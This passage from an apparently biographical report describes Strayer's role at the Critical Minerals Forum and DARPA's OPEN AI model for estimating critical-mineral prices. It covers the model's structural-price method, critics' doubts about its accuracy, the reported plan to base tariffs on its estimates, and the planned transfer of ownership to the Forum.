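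## What the press reports about his work at the Critical Minerals Forum

After ITI, Strayer went to work at the Critical Minerals Forum, which wants manufacturers to buy more of their metals from Western mines. The forum uses an AI model paid for by the Pentagon to help manufacturers and mines agree on prices. The job returned him to a complaint he had made about Huawei, that Chinese state support keeps prices too low for competitors to survive.

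The fullest account of the Forum is Reuters' *Pentagon's AI metals program goes private in bid to boost Western supply*, from May 2025. The Forum had first met with members in November 2024 and by May had more than 30, including the carmaker Volkswagen, the copper miner South32, the rare earths producer MP Materials and the defence contractor RTX. Membership later grew to more than 50 companies, according to Mining and Energy's *Silver47 Exploration Invited to Join DARPA-Sponsored Critical Minerals Forum*.

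In May 2025 the Forum had fewer than ten employees and did not disclose its budget. Its members make up the board. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has no seat on it but planned to fund the programme until at least 2029. Strayer offered new members 14 months of free membership while the Pentagon paid for data, the Forum's biggest cost. The Forum had not decided whether to charge all members after that or only those who wanted more detailed data.

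Strayer told Reuters that the Forum would use its government connections to put mining projects in touch with investors and with manufacturers that needed a more secure supply. Nevada officials had just said they would work with the Forum and its model to attract copper smelting to the state. The United States has only two copper smelters and imports nearly half the copper it needs. The plan was at an early stage, as Nevada was still looking for a smelter.

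Later that month Pathfinder Tonopah, which is developing a copper and molybdenum mine in Nevada, joined the Forum. In the Forum's press release (Critical Minerals Forum, 2025), Strayer said that competing with China "requires innovation, not imitation". He expected the company to contribute to work on new mining techniques, American refining and protection against export restrictions, but did not explain what it would do.

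### How OPEN works

DARPA launched the AI programme, Open Price Exploration for National Security (OPEN), in October 2023 with help from the US Geological Survey. Copper trades in large amounts on public exchanges, so anyone can look up its price. But gallium, germanium and antimony trade in small amounts, and their prices vary widely between regions. According to the International Energy Agency's *Executive summary*, gallium recently cost around five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much. Manufacturers can't tell from such prices what the metals cost to produce.

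By May 2025, OPEN's developers were training the model on more than 70 data sets about mining and metals, from sources including the Commerce Department and the pricing firm Benchmark Mineral Intelligence. Some of this data is not public, and the Forum told Reuters that this set the model apart from ChatGPT.

One part of the system estimates what DARPA calls a structural price. S&P Global (2024), whose commodities division is one of the contractors, reported that DARPA defines this as the total cost of the inputs, including labour and processing, needed to produce one more unit of a material at a given time and place. The programme bases the estimate on costs to try to exclude alleged Chinese market manipulation. A Chinese company that sells at a loss, for example, should not pull the estimate down. The Chinese embassy told Reuters that China manages its rare earth exports under World Trade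 Organization rules.

It is unclear whether the definition includes the cost of building a mine. The cost of one more tonne normally excludes past construction spending, which investors need to recover. *AI Reconstructs Critical Minerals Pricing*, by Li (2026), a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, lists capital spending among OPEN's inputs, so the developers may be using a broader measure than the definition suggests.

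Another part of the system forecasts supply and demand. *DARPA OPEN*, a page by Charles River Analytics, one of the contractors, describes a prototype in which users enter an assumption about the future, such as a strike, a natural disaster or a new regulation, and get a forecast for a particular mineral and region. The forecast gives a range of possible outcomes and how likely each one is.

Reuters gave the example of a manufacturer deciding whether to invest in an American nickel mine or agree to buy its future output. Indonesia produces more nickel than any other country, so the decision depends heavily on whether the United States puts a 100% tariff on Indonesian nickel. The manufacturer could enter the tariff into the model and see how much nickel would probably be available in 2028. If supplies looked short, the American mine would be more attractive. A promise to buy its nickel would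 help the mine's owner borrow money to build it.

The two companies would then use the model's data to negotiate a long-term contract. Suppose the model estimated the mine's costs at $20,000 a tonne when the market price was $15,000. A contract at $20,000 would keep the mine open even if overproduction elsewhere pushed the market price down to $12,000. But the manufacturer would then pay $8,000 a tonne more than a competitor that bought on the open market.

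Reuters noted that the plan assumes buyers will pay extra for a guaranteed supply. That is plausible for a defence contractor that needs a small amount of a metal and can't build its product without it, but less plausible for a company that makes cheap batteries.

### Doubts about accuracy

Ian Lange, who teaches mining economics at the Colorado School of Mines, told Reuters he had "tried to politely say I think this is worthless". He compared OPEN's task with forecasting in the much larger oil market, where he said machine learning had not made prices easier to predict than they were five years earlier.

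The programme's supporters answer that OPEN is mainly for metals that rarely trade, or whose prices some producers push down by flooding the market. At the launch, DARPA's *Increasing Transparency in Critical Materials Price, Supply, and Demand Forecasts* (2023) had already ruled out predicting the prices of publicly traded assets.

This answers part of Lange's criticism well. Estimating the cost of refining germanium differs from guessing next year's oil price, and even a rough estimate can help a buyer with almost no other information. Nick Myers, who runs the rare earths processor Phoenix Tailings, planned to use the Forum's data when negotiating with customers and called it "one of the tools to get more information". But Lange's criticism still applies to the forecasts, which OPEN's developers want to use to guide investment decisions at least 15 years ahead.

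Thin trading also makes a reliable model harder to build because, as Li points out, the markets most in need of a reference price have the least training data. Mining companies had similar worries at the start. Austin Devaney of Piedmont Lithium told S&P Global that he would welcome an unbiased view of future prices, but worried mainly about the tool's accuracy and the risk that someone could manipulate the data.

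BusinessLIVE's *Pentagon plans AI-based program to estimate prices of critical minerals* (2024) reports that the London Metal Exchange, the main market for industrial metals, said its prices came from "real world transactions". The exchange has a commercial interest in defending its prices, but a sale does show what someone was willing to pay, which a cost estimate does not. Market prices can also go badly wrong. DARPA's planning documents cited the exchange's 2022 nickel crisis, according to Reuters' *Pentagon plans AI-based program to estimate prices for critical minerals* (2024). The exchange had suspended nickel trading and cancelled trades after the price soared.

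DARPA's call for proposals, *Open Price Exploration for National security (OPEN)* (2023), included backtesting, which means running a model on past data and checking its predictions against what happened. The agency also planned to evaluate the models continuously and compare them with a baseline. No results from these tests seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether OPEN does better than a much simpler method.

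Analysts could check some of its output fairly easily, by comparing a supply forecast with later production, or a cost estimate with a mine's accounts if the owner shares them. But nobody can observe what a metal would have cost without Chinese intervention, so the developers have to decide how much of a Chinese producer's low price comes from subsidies and how much from cheaper labour, larger plants or better technology. Their estimate could be wrong even if the model predicts supply well.

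### The reference price plan

In February 2026 Reuters reported that the Trump administration planned to use OPEN to help set reference prices for critical minerals. Earlier that month Vice President JD Vance had proposed that the United States and more than 50 other countries adopt such prices at each stage of production and support them with adjustable tariffs. Officials were starting with at least four minerals: germanium, gallium, antimony and tungsten.

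This would be a much bigger role for the programme, because companies can ignore an estimate they find unconvincing but not a tariff. In January 2024 Reuters' sources said the Pentagon did not intend to set an official metals price, and DARPA said possible conflicts with exchanges were "beyond the scope" of OPEN.

Reuters based its report of OPEN's new role on three unnamed people with direct knowledge of the plan. The White House and the Pentagon did not respond to Reuters. The evidence for the wider price policy is official. Two days after the report, the US trade negotiator's office, USTR (2026), said the administration was preparing to negotiate a minerals agreement with other countries. Its request for public comment said it expected all parties to commit to minimum prices or other price mechanisms. It is therefore fairly certain that the administration wanted some kind of managed price,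 but less certain that OPEN would calculate it.

A minimum price is meant to reassure investors in new mines, which take many years to build. Prices outside China are already high, but Li argues that investors need to know they won't collapse once China resumes exports. The administration was moving away from guaranteeing minimum prices to individual companies because Congress had not provided the money. Tariffs would instead pass much of the cost to buyers. In Reuters' example, a higher antimony price could help American mining projects but raise costs for carmakers, which use the metal in adhesives and other products.

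Even with tariffs, miners might not get the reference price. Nathaniel Horadam, a former Energy Department official who managed lending to minerals projects, told Reuters that producers protected by the tariffs would still compete with each other and could undercut it. A tariff on lithium alone would also not cover much of the lithium Americans buy, because the United States makes few battery components but imports many laptops with lithium batteries. Reuters could not establish whether the prices would be fixed or move with the market, or whether every country in the bloc would use the same ones.

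The Forum responded that it focused on finding and supporting commercially viable mining and processing projects "rather than on government policy". It also said it had worked with "government-funded partners" to stress-test AI models. In its response, the Forum described its own work and did not deny that the government planned to use OPEN.

The separation from policy would be harder to maintain if the Forum owned the model behind the tariffs. According to the electronics trade publication I-Connect007, the Forum already provides input to create and refine OPEN's models, and one of its members is Almonty, a major Western tungsten producer. Tungsten is among the first four minerals in the reported plan, and a tungsten miner would benefit from a high reference price. There is no evidence that Almonty has influenced the estimates, and the Forum's manufacturing members have the opposite interest.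 But many companies that would pay the tariff are not members.

Li raises a similar concern about China. A dominant supplier had little reason to interfere with OPEN while it was only a research tool. If the model's output determined tariffs, the supplier could try to distort that output by changing the export data or domestic prices it publishes.

### Who controls OPEN

Reuters' two reports appear to disagree about when the Forum took over the programme. In May 2025 Reuters wrote that the Forum already had control, but in February 2026 it wrote that the transfer would happen in 2027. The likely explanation is in the earlier article, which described OPEN as having gone private but also reported that DARPA would keep funding the programme and would hand over the model's intellectual property by the beginning of 2027. The Forum's members were to be the first users, but DARPA had not yet given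 up ownership.

The transfer had probably not happened by early December 2026. In late November, DARPA's programme page, *Open Price Exploration for National Security*, still described OPEN as a DARPA programme and did not mention a handover. This is weak evidence, since agencies often leave old descriptions online, but it fits the planned date, and no announcement of a completed transfer has emerged. If DARPA keeps to its funding plan, the Forum will depend on Pentagon money for at least two years after it takes ownership.

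Strayer himself has said little in public about these changes. Reuters attributed the February 2026 statement to the Forum and did not quote him. His latest known appearance was on the Stanford Mineral-X panel on AI and digitisation in Africa in June 2026. He was due to speak alongside Zambia's ambassador to the United States, a year after Forum officials told Reuters that Zambia and the Democratic Republic of Congo were considering whether to join. The programme does not record what he said. His most recent known remarks are from May 2025 and are about minerals. He does not seem to have commented publicly on AI regulation since leaving ITI.
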